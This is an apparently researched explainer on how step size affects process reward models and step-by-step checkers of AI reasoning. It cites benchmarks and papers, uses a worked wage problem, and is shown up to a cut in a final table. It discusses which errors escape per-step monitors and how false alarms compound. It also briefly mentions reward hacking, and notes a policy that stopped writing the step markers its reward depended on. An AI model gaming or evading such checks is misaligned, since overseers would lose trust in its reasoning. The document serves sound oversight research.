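# How step size in AI reasoning changes which errors a step-by-step check can catch

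## What is a reasoning step, and who decides where it ends?

Process oversight means judging the steps an AI system takes to reach an answer, as well as the answer itself. Researchers apply it mostly to large language models, which write out their reasoning on hard problems before giving an answer. A checker (a person, a second model or a program) reads that reasoning and gives a verdict on each step. The reasoning is one long string of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits and symbols), so someone or something has to divide it into steps before the checking can start. A step is any stretch of reasoning that receives one verdict. Its end is called a step boundary, and the amount of reasoning it contains is its step size, or granularity.

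In one word problem, a man takes a 20-day job. He earns 60 dollars for each day he works, loses 30 dollars for each day he misses, and ends with 660 dollars. How many days did he miss? If he missed n days, he worked 20 − n, so 60(20 − n) − 30n = 660 and n = 6. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem, with a correct solution, to show a checking model what good checking looks like.

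Now suppose two students get it wrong. One writes the right equation but slips in the algebra and turns −60n − 30n into −30n. The other misreads the question and pays the man for all 20 days, which gives 1200 − 30n = 660. Both arrive at n = 18. (A man who missed 18 days would end up owing 420 dollars, so the answer is easy to refute. But the number 18 carries no trace of which mistake produced it.)

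### Scoring answers and scoring steps

Much of the work on steps comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model, called the policy, writes many solutions, a scoring procedure rewards them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a rule that checks the answer the model puts in a box and, for programming problems, a compiler that runs the code against test cases. Under such a rule, both wrong solutions to the wage problem score 0, and the penalty falls on their sound lines as well as the faulty one in each. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever an automatic check exists but don't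 show which step caused the failure.

A process reward adds up scores for the steps instead:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ

A process reward model, or PRM, is a model trained to score each step of a solution, given the question and all the reasoning up to and including that step. Rahman and colleagues train both a PRM and an outcome model. Their outcome model returns a single yes or no for the solution, while their PRM labels every step "correct" or "incorrect" and then gives an overall verdict.

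A PRM needs labelled steps to learn from. People can write the labels, as they did for PRM800K, a well-known dataset that treats each line of a solution as a step. The main automatic method uses rollouts. A rollout is a completion sampled from a partial solution: the policy starts from the end of some step and finishes the problem, many times over. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, give the arithmetic. With M rollouts from the end of step i, the estimated value of that position is

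Q = (rollouts that reach the right answer) ÷ M

One labelling rule calls the step good if Q is above zero, meaning at least one rollout succeeded. Xiong and colleagues point out that this rule ignores whether a step raises or lowers the chance of success. A step that raises it from 10% to 50% gets the same label as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. They therefore also test rules that use the change in value from one step to the next. In the wage problem, rollouts that begin just after the misreading would mostly end at 18, unless the policy went back and corrected the mistake. But rollouts begin only at step boundaries, so a drop in value in the middle of a step is measured only at the end of that step, and the label applies to the whole step.

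### A division into steps, stated formally

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, give a definition broad enough to cover all of this. In slightly adapted notation, take a solution y of N tokens and choose boundaries

0 = k₀ < k₁ < k₂ < … < kₘ = N

Step i consists of the tokens after position kᵢ₋₁, up to and including position kᵢ. A PRM is then a function from the solution to a list of pairs, each holding a step and its score:

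f(y) = ((step 1, r₁), (step 2, r₂), …, (step m, rₘ))

The steps have no gaps or overlaps, so joining them gives back the original solution. With only one step (m = 1), the whole solution gets a single score, which is an outcome reward. Sullivan and Koller therefore treat an outcome reward model as a "trivial" PRM. With one step per token (m = N), every token is scored separately. Outcome rewards are thus at the coarse end of the same scale as process rewards. A solution of N tokens has N − 1 places where a step could end, so it can be divided in 2ᴺ⁻¹ ways, which is more than 10⁵⁹ for a solution of 200 tokens.

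One division refines another if it keeps all of the other's boundaries and adds new ones, and "finer" then has a precise meaning. Divisions made by different rules usually don't refine each other. If one cuts every hundred tokens and another cuts at every blank line, each will have boundaries the other lacks, so calling one finer only means that its steps are shorter on average.

Rahman and colleagues present the solution to the wage problem in three steps: define the variable, set up the earnings, and write and solve the equation. The solution also divides cleanly into smaller steps, one for each algebraic move. Bold marks the first wrong line.

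| Three steps | One step per move | Correct | Algebra slip | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Name the unknown | n missed, 20 − n worked | n missed, 20 − n worked | n missed, 20 − n worked |
| Step 2 | Write the earnings | 60(20 − n) − 30n | 60(20 − n) − 30n | **60 × 20 − 30n** |
| Step 3 | Set equal to 660 | 60(20 − n) − 30n = 660 | 60(20 − n) − 30n = 660 | 60 × 20 − 30n = 660 |
| | Multiply out | 1200 − 60n − 30n = 660 | 1200 − 60n − 30n = 660 | 1200 − 30n = 660 |
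| | Combine terms | 1200 − 90n = 660 | **1200 − 30n = 660** | (nothing to combine) |
| | Subtract 1200 | −90n = −540 | −30n = −540 | −30n = −540 |
| | Divide | n = 6 | n = 18 | n = 18 |

When the whole solution counts as one step, both wrong solutions get the same verdict. When it is split into three steps, the slip falls in step 3 and the misreading in step 2. When each move is its own step, the slip falls in the fifth of seven steps, while the misreading stays in the second because that step already contained nothing else. The line 1200 − 30n = 660 appears in both wrong solutions, but it is the error in one and follows correctly from an earlier error in the other.

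In that last case, every line after the misreading is correct algebra applied to a false equation, so annotators could reasonably label those lines right or wrong. A first-error label avoids this dispute by marking only the earliest wrong step and either treating later steps as invalid or leaving them unjudged. For example, ProcessBench, a test set of 3,400 solutions that Rahman and colleagues use to evaluate their models, requires the checker to name the earliest wrong step or conclude that there is none. Other test sets label every step. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, evaluate their checkers on one such set, Hard2Verify, where solutions average about 9.3 steps, of which human annotators marked about 3.9 wrong.

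### Who sets the boundary

In Sullivan and Koller's definition, the scoring function returns both the steps and their scores, so in theory the checker sets the step boundaries. In practice, a fixed rule or the policy has often already set them.

| Boundary rule | Who sets the boundary | What one step holds |
|---|---|---|
| Line break or blank line | Outside rule | A short paragraph or one displayed equation |
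| Sentence end | Outside rule | One sentence |
| Cue phrase ("Wait", "Therefore") | Outside rule | The text from one cue to the next |
| Fixed token count | Outside rule | The same amount of text each time |
| Low-confidence token | Outside rule that reads the policy's probabilities | The text between points where the policy was unsure |
| Second model with segmenting instructions | Checker | Whatever that model takes for one unit |
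| Tag or numbered heading | Policy | Whatever the policy puts between two marks |
| Tactic in a proof assistant | Checker's language fixes the unit, policy picks the command | One command |
| Lemma | Policy or human author | One statement with its own proof |

A reasoning step usually ends at a blank line. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) found no agreement in the literature on what a step is, but they found this rule the most widely adopted, because current models put a break between thoughts without being prompted. Across their models and test sets, steps split this way averaged between 28 and 46 tokens, or a sentence or two. Harder problems brought many more steps of about the same length. The same 14-billion-parameter model averaged 14 steps on simple word problems and 469 on problems from AIME, a demanding high-school competition.

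Splitting at blank lines is unreliable because they reflect the layout of the text, not necessarily its reasoning. Wang and colleagues note that the rule can wrongly split a piece of code, an algebraic derivation that runs over several lines, or the cases of a simple enumeration. It also fails for a model that uses single line breaks or few breaks of any kind. Xiong and colleagues show a solution in which the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" form one step and the equation they introduce forms the next, which leaves a checker little to check in the first step. Wang and colleagues modify the rule to require the end of a sentence before the blank line, but they say a dedicated segmentation model would be better.

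Other outside rules avoid this fault but have different ones. *Learning to Revise Reasoning with Segment-wise On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares four of them, in a method where a stronger model rewrites parts of a weaker model's reasoning. Cutting at full stops keeps a sentence's context together, while cutting at commas can separate an operation from its justification. Line breaks worked nearly as well as full stops on one set of programming problems but did worse on another. Cuts based on a length of 2,048 tokens can split a step or include part of the next. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) nevertheless uses a fixed token budget per step, on the grounds that it is simple and robust. Its real advantage is that the policy can't change the number of steps by changing its punctuation.

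Splitting at cue phrases is meant to follow the meaning more closely. *ATTNPO* (2026) uses a list of phrases that mark turns in the reasoning, though the rule needs a fair amount of tuning to work. "First" or "Therefore" opens a new segment only after a blank line, while "Wait", which signals doubt, opens one anywhere. A segment that opens with "Therefore" is then merged into the one before it, because it sums up what came earlier. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) instead uses the policy's probabilities, placing the boundaries so that each segment has roughly the same number of tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9.

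Wang and colleagues decided against using a language model on the checker's side to split the reasoning into steps, because the boundaries change from one run to the next. The segmenting model may also alter the text while copying it, in which case the checker judges reasoning that the policy never wrote.

Sometimes nobody chooses the boundaries. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of solutions to the same question and compares their outcome rewards. Sullivan and Koller proved that, under mild assumptions, this is equivalent to training with process rewards, where the steps are the stretches that several solutions share token for token and each step's score is the average outcome reward of the solutions that share it. Suppose the group is the three solutions in the table, with outcome rewards 1, 0 and 0. All three start identically, and that opening scores 1/3. The solution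 with the misreading then diverges, and the rest of it scores 0. The correct solution and the one with the algebra slip stay identical until they combine terms, and that stretch scores 1/2. After that, the correct solution scores 1 and the other scores 0. The boundaries fall exactly where the mistakes do, but only because the sampled solutions happened to match up to those points.

The remaining option is to let the policy mark its own steps. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned their policy on 113,000 problems with step-tagged solutions so that it would write the tags reliably. *PDCR* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, avoids this approach because it requires an extra training stage. Prompting needs no such stage. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) tells the model to organise its reasoning under numbered headings, which define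 the steps, and uses other repeated headings when the numbers are missing. Belkhiter and colleagues consider prompted markers unreliable because ordinary training doesn't teach models to write them. Letting the policy draw the boundaries also lets it influence its own reward, which depends on them. *ExpRL* (2026) reports one training setup in which the policy almost stopped writing the markers.

In proof assistants such as Lean, the grammar of the language determines where a step ends. A proof assistant is a program in which a user states a theorem formally and builds a proof that the computer checks. A goal is a statement still to be proved, together with the facts available for proving it. A tactic is a command that either replaces the current goal with simpler goals or proves it. A lemma is an intermediate statement with its own proof, which a larger proof can cite. A small trusted core,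 called the kernel, checks every inference the tactics generate, so a bug in a tactic doesn't let a false theorem through. The boundaries between steps are exact, but step size still varies a lot. Given the wage equation, a Lean user can obtain n = 6 with a single tactic for linear arithmetic or write each algebraic move as a separate command.

### The case against fixed steps

Ordinary reasoning has no such grammar, and DeepSeek gave this as a reason for abandoning process reward models (PRMs). *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three objections. The first is that a fine-grained step is hard to define explicitly in general reasoning. The second is that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and manual ones don't scale. The third is that a trained reward model invites reward hacking,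 where the policy learns to score well without reasoning well. DeepSeek granted that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and added that its own failures don't show the approach can't work. The company also needed step boundaries in a separate attempt at tree search, where it prompted its model to tag the reasoning steps, though it blamed that failure on the size of the search space and the difficulty of training a model to evaluate positions.

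This is one laboratory's account of its early experience, and it includes no figures. The claim is also limited by the word "general", since few people would dispute dividing the wage problem into three steps. Later work got past the practical obstacle, at least in mathematics. Rahman and colleagues trained a policy on the overall verdict of a PRM that first explains and judges each step. The policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained on known correct answers. They taught the policy to mark its steps with tags, which give the checker boundaries but don't define what a step is.

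Defining a reasoning step looks no easier in late 2026. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) tests whether three kinds of signal can identify the key steps of a solution in advance: the model's uncertainty about the next token, easily computed cues in the text, and simple classifiers applied to the model's internal states. These signals reach an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is below the 0.75 that the paper takes as the practical minimum. The paper also finds that the chance of finishing correctly has 1.51 to 3.93 times as much variance between segments as between single tokens. Segments therefore seem to be a better unit than tokens, even though the available signals are poor at identifying which segments matter. Most of these experiments use models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might give clearer signals.

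In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of the rules themselves. They argue that "Rigid Segmentation", their name for cutting at line breaks or fixed delimiters, often conflicts with the flow of the reasoning. Their main example is computer code, where one line may make sense only inside a block that closes twenty lines later. Judging every line adds noise and breaks up the syntax, while judging each function as a whole loses most of the detail that made process rewards attractive. They add that a PRM may give valid work a low score only because it was cut at an awkward place. They argue this from the nature of code and don't measure how often it happens, but the split between words and equation in Xiong and colleagues' example is the same fault in mathematics.

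They propose three solutions. A model could learn to place its own boundary tokens. A PRM could score several step sizes at once, giving small rewards for correct syntax in a line and larger ones for correct logic in a whole block. Or researchers could abandon discrete steps and have a separate critic monitor the policy's internal states and intervene only when the reasoning starts to go wrong.

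## Do smaller steps make an error easier to locate?

Finding an error can mean noticing that a solution is wrong, judging every step, or identifying the first wrong step. In the wage problem, checking the answer shows that there is an error, but identifying the line where −60n − 30n became −30n requires reading up to that line and accepting every line before it. Smaller steps locate an error more precisely if the checker picks the right step. It is harder to say whether the checker picks the right step more often, because each extra step is another chance to reject correct work.

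### Noticing an error and naming its place

Experts agree much more readily on whether a solution contains an error than on where the error is. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) collected 237 step-numbered solutions by frontier models to 79 hard physics questions, and compared physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two language models. The two sets of labels agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both identified a step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% by chance. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed on the exact step 43.4% of the time, and to within one step 64.3% of the time. So a good share of the disagreement is between neighbouring steps, and smaller steps would give annotators more neighbouring steps to disagree about.

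A checker can also name a precise step without having found an error there. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models 50 sound solutions, each paired with a wrong answer that the prompt presented as correct. The models flagged 58 percentage points more of these solutions than when they had the true answer. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed an intermediate step. The supplied answer gave them a reason to think the conclusion was wrong, and they picked a step that would explain why.

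Scoring rules that ignore an error's location therefore overstate a checker's ability. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests how well models judge proofs in advanced mathematics. It scores them first on the verdict alone, then also on whether their reasons and the location they give for the error match the experts'. The stricter rule lowers the average success rate on invalid proofs by 12.3 points. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, succeeds on 55.8% of them.

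### ProcessBench fixes the step size

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. Its 3,400 cases use problems from four existing sets: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad problems). Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest wrong step or recorded that there was none. Three to five annotators reviewed each solution, stopping once three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions because no three did. Since the remaining cases are the ones where experts can agree on a location, scores on them probably overstate how well a checker would do on unfiltered model solutions.

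The score combines two accuracies. A_wrong is the share of wrong solutions for which the checker names exactly the right step, and A_sound is the share of sound solutions that it passes. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × A_wrong × A_sound ÷ (A_wrong + A_sound)

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of sound solutions a checker passes and the share of errors it locates, so it is low when either share is low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed every sound solution in the GSM8K subset but located only 15.5% of the errors. Its F1 was 26.8, while the ordinary average would be 57.8. A solution counts as wrong if its reasoning is faulty, even if its final answer is correct. Annotators found a faulty step in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 3.5% in GSM8K.

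Zheng and colleagues noticed that splitting solutions at blank lines produced steps of very uneven size. Some solutions broke into many short, logically incomplete pieces, and others into long paragraphs that combined several moves. They replaced all the line breaks with spaces and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new paragraph breaks. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the team removed those whose final answer had changed. The resulting solutions average between 5 and 9 steps, depending on the subset. This makes the annotation consistent, but a ProcessBench score therefore applies to one step size, chosen by one model, and can't by itself show whether another size would work better.

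In the original ProcessBench tests in 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini led with an average F1 of 87.9, while the best PRM reached 56.5. More recent papers mostly use ProcessBench to compare methods on open models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) locates the error at the first step that scores below 0.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on large-scale step labels, is still the strongest PRM overall in its comparison. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 80.7% on wrong solutions and 95.3% on sound ones in the GSM8K subset. That works out to an F1 of 87.4, below the 93.2 that o1-mini scored on the same subset two years earlier. None of these results show how well the strongest current models could do.

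### Judging steps well and still missing the first error

For AI agents, which act through tools such as search engines and command lines, a step is usually one message from the agent, along with any tool call it contains. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 8,509 such steps from 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong. The paper measures the share of steps that a checker labels correctly, and the share of runs in which it finds the first wrong step or correctly finds none. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended thinking, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but scored only 65.8% on the second measure. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the second measure than on the first.

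Fan and colleagues suggest that a root cause is harder to identify than the damage that follows from it. Part of the gap between the two scores also comes from how they are calculated. Under their labelling rule, every step that depends on an earlier mistake is also wrong, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Suppose the first error in a ten-step run is at step 3, and every later step depends on it. A checker that marks only steps 5 to 10 as wrong still labels eight of the ten steps correctly, but it scores zero for finding the first error.

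Step accuracy also depends on the labelling rule. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as correct if it only restates an earlier error, but as wrong if it uses the error to reach a new conclusion. Under a different rule, the same checker could get a different step score on the same reasoning. The position of the first error would stay the same, which is a good reason to prefer that measure when comparing step sizes.

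### What smaller steps reveal

The clearest evidence that smaller steps help comes from addition problems. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with a row of four-digit numbers, add each neighbouring pair to make a shorter row, and repeat until one number is left. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. In half the cases, they change one digit in one of the results. A checker either reads the whole calculation in one pass and names the first wrong line, or checks one addition at a time. With two starting numbers, and so only one addition, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores about 99 as the checker either way. With eight, its F1 is 49.5 when it reads the whole calculation and 98.1 when it checks one addition at a time.

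This test doesn't isolate step size, because the one-at-a-time checker also receives only the addition it is checking. The method also doesn't always work well. When Wang and colleagues ran it on the same kind of task with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, F1 fell from 99.4 with two starting numbers to 46.6 with eight. False alarms accumulating over 28 checks could explain the drop, but so could missed errors.

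Ordinary solutions don't divide so cleanly, so on ProcessBench Fang and colleagues check one paragraph at a time and show the checker all the earlier paragraphs that it has accepted. Across six models and three subsets, F1 rose in 17 of the 18 comparisons and tied in the other. The two accuracies often moved in opposite directions, however, as they did for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

| ProcessBench subset | Average steps in a sound solution | First errors located: one pass | First errors located: by paragraph | Sound solutions passed: one pass | Sound solutions passed: by paragraph |
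|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.1 | 66.2% | 68.6% | 96.9% | 92.2% |
| MATH | 6.0 | 38.4% | 65.1% | 93.1% | 79.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.7 | 30.9% | 57.0% | 90.0% | 64.6% |

On the olympiad problems, checking by paragraph located nearly twice as many errors, but the share of sound solutions that the model rejected rose from 10% to 35%. This trade-off did not occur with the smallest model in the comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which located more errors and rejected fewer sound solutions in all three subsets, though it had been rejecting a third or more of sound solutions to begin with.

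A false statement can still go unnoticed in a paragraph. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to find a formula for the sequence with a₁ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ + 1. The terms are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, so the formula is aₙ = 2ⁿ − 1. The solution instead "proves" aₙ = 2n − 1 by induction, which means showing that the formula holds for the first term and that, if it holds for one term, it holds for the next. An ordinary process reward model (PRM) scores the steps in order. The bidirectional model also scores them in reverse, so that later steps count as evidence about earlier ones, and takes a weighted average of the two scores.

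| Step | What the solution does | Ordinary PRM | Bidirectional PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computes 3, 7, 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Notes that aₙ + 1 gives powers of 2, conjectures aₙ = 2n − 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 3 | Checks the first term: 1 = 2 × 1 − 1 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Assumes aₖ = 2k − 1, writes aₖ₊₁ = 2aₖ + 1 = 2(k + 1) − 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 5 | Concludes that the formula holds for every n | 0.99 | 0.17 |

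The ordinary PRM gives every step 0.99 or more. Yet step 4 contains a plain falsehood. It sets up the induction, applies the rule for the sequence and claims an equality, all under one verdict. Cut it after "aₖ₊₁ = 2aₖ + 1" and substitute the assumption, and the remaining claim is

2(2k − 1) + 1 = 2(k + 1) − 1

The left side is 4k − 1 and the right side is 2k + 1. They agree when k = 1, but when k = 2 they are 7 and 5, so a checker can reject the equation without knowing what induction is. But dividing a solution into smaller steps only separates what is already written. This solution never writes out the substitution, so a checker given the smaller step would still have to do it. Zhang and colleagues didn't rerun their model on smaller steps, so it is unknown whether the model would then have caught the error.

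Splitting the reasoning into smaller steps also wouldn't settle where the first error is. The label puts it in step 2, because the conjectured formula gives 5 for the third term, whereas step 1 computed 7. But one could argue that a conjecture is only a proposal, so the first false claim comes in step 4. In the physics pilot, how to treat exploratory reasoning caused more disagreement than anything else.

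It may be enough to use smaller steps only where something looks wrong. Wang and colleagues check whether each block of reasoning follows from what came before and whether the next block can properly build on it. If the block passes the first check but fails the second, they split both blocks into smaller units and check again. A final stage compares several possible locations for the error, including earlier ones. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the GSM8K subset, the full method located 68.1% of errors, compared with 50.7% without the splitting.

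That comparison probably overstates how useful the splitting is. With all three of its additions removed, the method located 56.3%, more than with only the splitting removed, so the parts evidently depend on each other. Plain paragraph-by-paragraph checking, run by the same team on the same model, also located 68.1%. Across the team's four models, the full method's F1 on this subset ranges from 0.2 points below that of plain checking to 1.1 above it. The full method has a larger advantage in locating errors in medical reasoning, but there it also rejects more of the sound solutions.

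### Moving the boundaries

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of disturbing the step boundaries. They merged some ProcessBench steps, split others and inserted noise, then reran both of their models. The ordinary PRM's F1 fell by 7.52% and the bidirectional model's by 5.24%.

These are relative falls from low starting points. The ordinary model's average F1 dropped by 1.85 points from 24.6, and the bidirectional model's dropped by 1.58 from 30.2. The authors describe the bidirectional model as significantly more stable, but the two drops differ by only about a quarter of a point. Each average covers twelve results (four subsets and three ways of training), with falls ranging from zero to 6 points. The largest falls are on GSM8K, where the models' scores started highest.

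The bigger problem for the question of step size is that the results pool all three disturbances. Merging two steps makes the target larger, provided the labels move with the boundaries, and splitting one makes it smaller, so the two could have opposite effects that partly cancel. The test shows that a small PRM, built on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, loses a little accuracy when the boundaries aren't the usual ones. It doesn't show whether larger or smaller steps would be better, and it doesn't test a checker trained on merged steps.

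### Long reasoning in larger pieces

ProcessBench solutions are short compared with the output of models that reason at length. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test set called DeltaBench from 1,236 long pieces of reasoning, which average 4,418 tokens. They thought steps were too small a unit because there were too many for people to label, and many were overly fine or added little to the reasoning. So they split the text at blank lines and then had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask. There are 16 sections on average, with roughly 276 tokens in each. Annotators judged each section, and if they found an error they also recorded the step where it first appeared. A checker can therefore be tested on whole sections, while the labels still record the error's location more precisely.

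The models of early 2025 were bad at identifying all the wrong sections. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 of 40.8, which isn't comparable with ProcessBench's F1 because it is calculated differently. The effect of length will probably hold up longer than these scores. General models that read the whole text at once got markedly worse as it grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000. PRMs, which score one section after another, were more stable but scored lower overall. He and colleagues attribute the difference to sequential checking, which fits the results on sums. But they didn't test the same checkers on the original, smaller steps, so DeltaBench supports sections as a practical unit for labelling without showing whether they make errors easier to find.

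### How false alarms add up

Suppose a checker wrongly flags a share q of sound steps, each independently of the others, and rejects a solution if it flags any step. A sound solution with m steps gets through only if all m verdicts are right, which has probability (1 − q)ᵐ. The chance of a false alarm is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

| Steps in a sound solution | Chance of a false alarm if q is 2% | Value of q that would keep this chance at 5% |
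|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.51% |
| 40 | 55% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.05% |

Splitting a solution at blank lines can produce far more than 100 steps, and one model averaged 469 on AIME problems. If the chance q of wrongly flagging a sound step is 2%, only about one sound solution in 13,000 would pass at that length. Splitting every step into k smaller ones leaves the overall risk of a false alarm unchanged only if q falls to about q/k. It could fall that far, since a smaller claim is often easier to verify, but a smaller drop would increase the overall risk.

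False alarms also make errors harder to locate, because the checker can only name the right step if it accepts every step before it. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects a correct step with probability q and recognises the first error, in step j, with probability d. Its chance of naming the right step is then d(1 − q)ʲ⁻¹. If q is 2% and the first error is in step 21, there is about a one-third chance that the checker flags an earlier, correct step instead.

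The 2% is an illustration, but measured rates are similar. *VeryTrace* (2026), a system that translates reasoning into a formal notation and checks it step by step, wrongly rejects 11.4% of sound GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench. At 5.1 steps each, that is about 2.3% per step. The same calculation for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which checked the solutions by paragraph, gives about 1.6% per step on GSM8K, 3.8% on MATH and 4.9% on OlympiadBench. Most of its wrong rejections on olympiad problems therefore happen because the steps are harder, not because there are more of them. At the GSM8K rate, it would have passed 87% of sound olympiad solutions instead of 65%.

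The formula assumes that false alarms on different steps are independent, which is unlikely with real checkers. A checker that has misread the question, or doesn't know a piece of notation, will tend to flag several steps of the same solution. False alarms then bunch together in fewer solutions, and the formula overstates how many get rejected. If all the false alarms fall on the same 2% of solutions, the risk of a false rejection stays at 2% however many steps there are. If they are spread so that no solution gets a second false alarm until every solution has one, the risk is m × q, or 20% for 10 steps and 80% for 40. Independence gives 18% and 55%. The formula is therefore close to the worst case for short solutions, but for long ones the risk depends heavily on how the false alarms cluster. Yeadon and colleagues also had monitors read one step at a time and flagged a solution if any step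 failed. They reported these results separately from their main comparison, partly because false alarms accumulate with length under that rule.

One remedy is to check every flagged step again. If the second check made its mistakes independently of the first, it would remove nearly all the false alarms. *AndroidFlux* (2026) describes a system in which one model looks for the first error in a phone-operating agent's run and another re-examines each candidate. The second check raised the share of reported errors that were genuine from 87.2% to 90.8%, with almost no loss in the number of genuine errors found. It removed about three in ten of the false alarms, which is useful but far fewer than an independent check would remove.

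In the wage problem, the correct solution has three steps in the coarse division and seven in the fine one. With a q of 2%, the checker rejects the three-step version 6% of the time and the seven-step version 13% of the time. It would need a q of 0.9% to reject the seven-step version only 6% of the time.

In the solution with the algebra slip, the checker must accept two sound steps before the error in the coarse division and four in the fine one, which it does 96% and 92% of the time, respectively. If it recognises the slip in 80% of cases when judging the large third step, it names the right step 77% of the time. To match that in the fine division, it must recognise the slip in at least 83% of cases. That seems a modest requirement, since the step contains only the claim that −60n − 30n equals −30n. A correct verdict is also more useful in the fine division, because it narrows the error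 to one move instead of five. The misreading is in the second step of both divisions, after one sound step, so the finer division doesn't change the chance of locating it.

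## Which errors escape when every step is judged on its own?

In the misread solution to the wage problem, a checker that reads the line 60 × 20 − 30n by itself can't find the error. The line is wrong only because the question says that the man earns his 60 dollars on the days he works.

Which errors a checker catches depends on both what it can read and how much reasoning each verdict covers. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, reading one addition at a time was enough because a wrong sum is a local error, meaning one step contains everything needed to find it. The false equality in the induction proof was also local. A non-local error lies in the relation between a step and something else, such as the question, a distant step, or a missing step.

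| Error | Smaller steps | Larger steps | More context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread question | No help once the wrong line stands alone | No help | Reveals it, if the checker reads the question |
| Missing case | No help, since there is no text to split | Help if one step holds all the cases and the conclusion | Helps if the checker asks whether the cases cover everything |
| Circular reasoning | No help: the loop runs through more steps | Help if the whole loop fits into one step | Helps if the checker tracks what each step relies on |
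| Contradiction between distant steps | No help: more steps separate the two | Help only if both fall in one step | Reveals it, if the checker compares the two |
| Small approximations that add up | Make it worse if the tolerance per step stays the same | Reveal it, if the checker can compute the true result | Helps if the checker keeps a running total of the error |

A misread question can survive very strict checking of everything after it. Even a proof assistant accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement.

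A missing case is hard to catch because there may be no wrong line until the end. Suppose a solution to x² = 3x reads "Let x be positive. Dividing by x gives x = 3", and then gives 3 as the only answer. The division is valid and 3 is a solution, but so is 0. Only the final claim is false, and rejecting it requires checking the case where x isn't positive.

Each inference in a circular argument can look fine on its own. A doctor might decide that a shadow on an X-ray is infected tissue because the patient has an infection, then diagnose the infection from the shadow.

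Approximation errors are the clearest reason to use larger steps. Suppose a checker accepts any step whose result is within 1% of the right value, given the step's inputs. If 50 steps in a row each overstate the result by 1%, the final figure is 1.01⁵⁰ = 1.64 times what it should be. Errors in random directions partly cancel, and the typical total is about 7%, but in both cases every step passes, so there is no first wrong step to label. Splitting each step in two and keeping the 1% tolerance would allow a factor of up to 2.70. To keep the total error within 1% over the original 50 steps, the checker would need a tolerance of about 0.02% per step.

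### Scores by type of error

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by type. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K to plant a particular kind of fault, producing 6,216 cases in nine categories, with an average of 13.4 steps. The score averages two F1 values, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising sound ones, and random guessing scores 50. F1 here is the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall, so these scores aren't comparable with ProcessBench's.

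The table compares people with two PRMs: PathFinder-PRM, from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), and GPRM, from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). The larger version of GPRM leads the comparison by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues in November 2026. Overall, people score 83.8, GPRM 74.6 and PathFinder-PRM 67.7.

| PRMBench category | Planted fault | People | PathFinder-PRM-7B | GPRM-14B | People's lead over GPRM |
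|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Circular Logic | The reasoning loops back to an earlier step | 81.7 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 16.9 |
| Prerequisite Sensitivity | A necessary premise or condition is missing | 81.6 | 61.7 | 65.9 | 15.7 |
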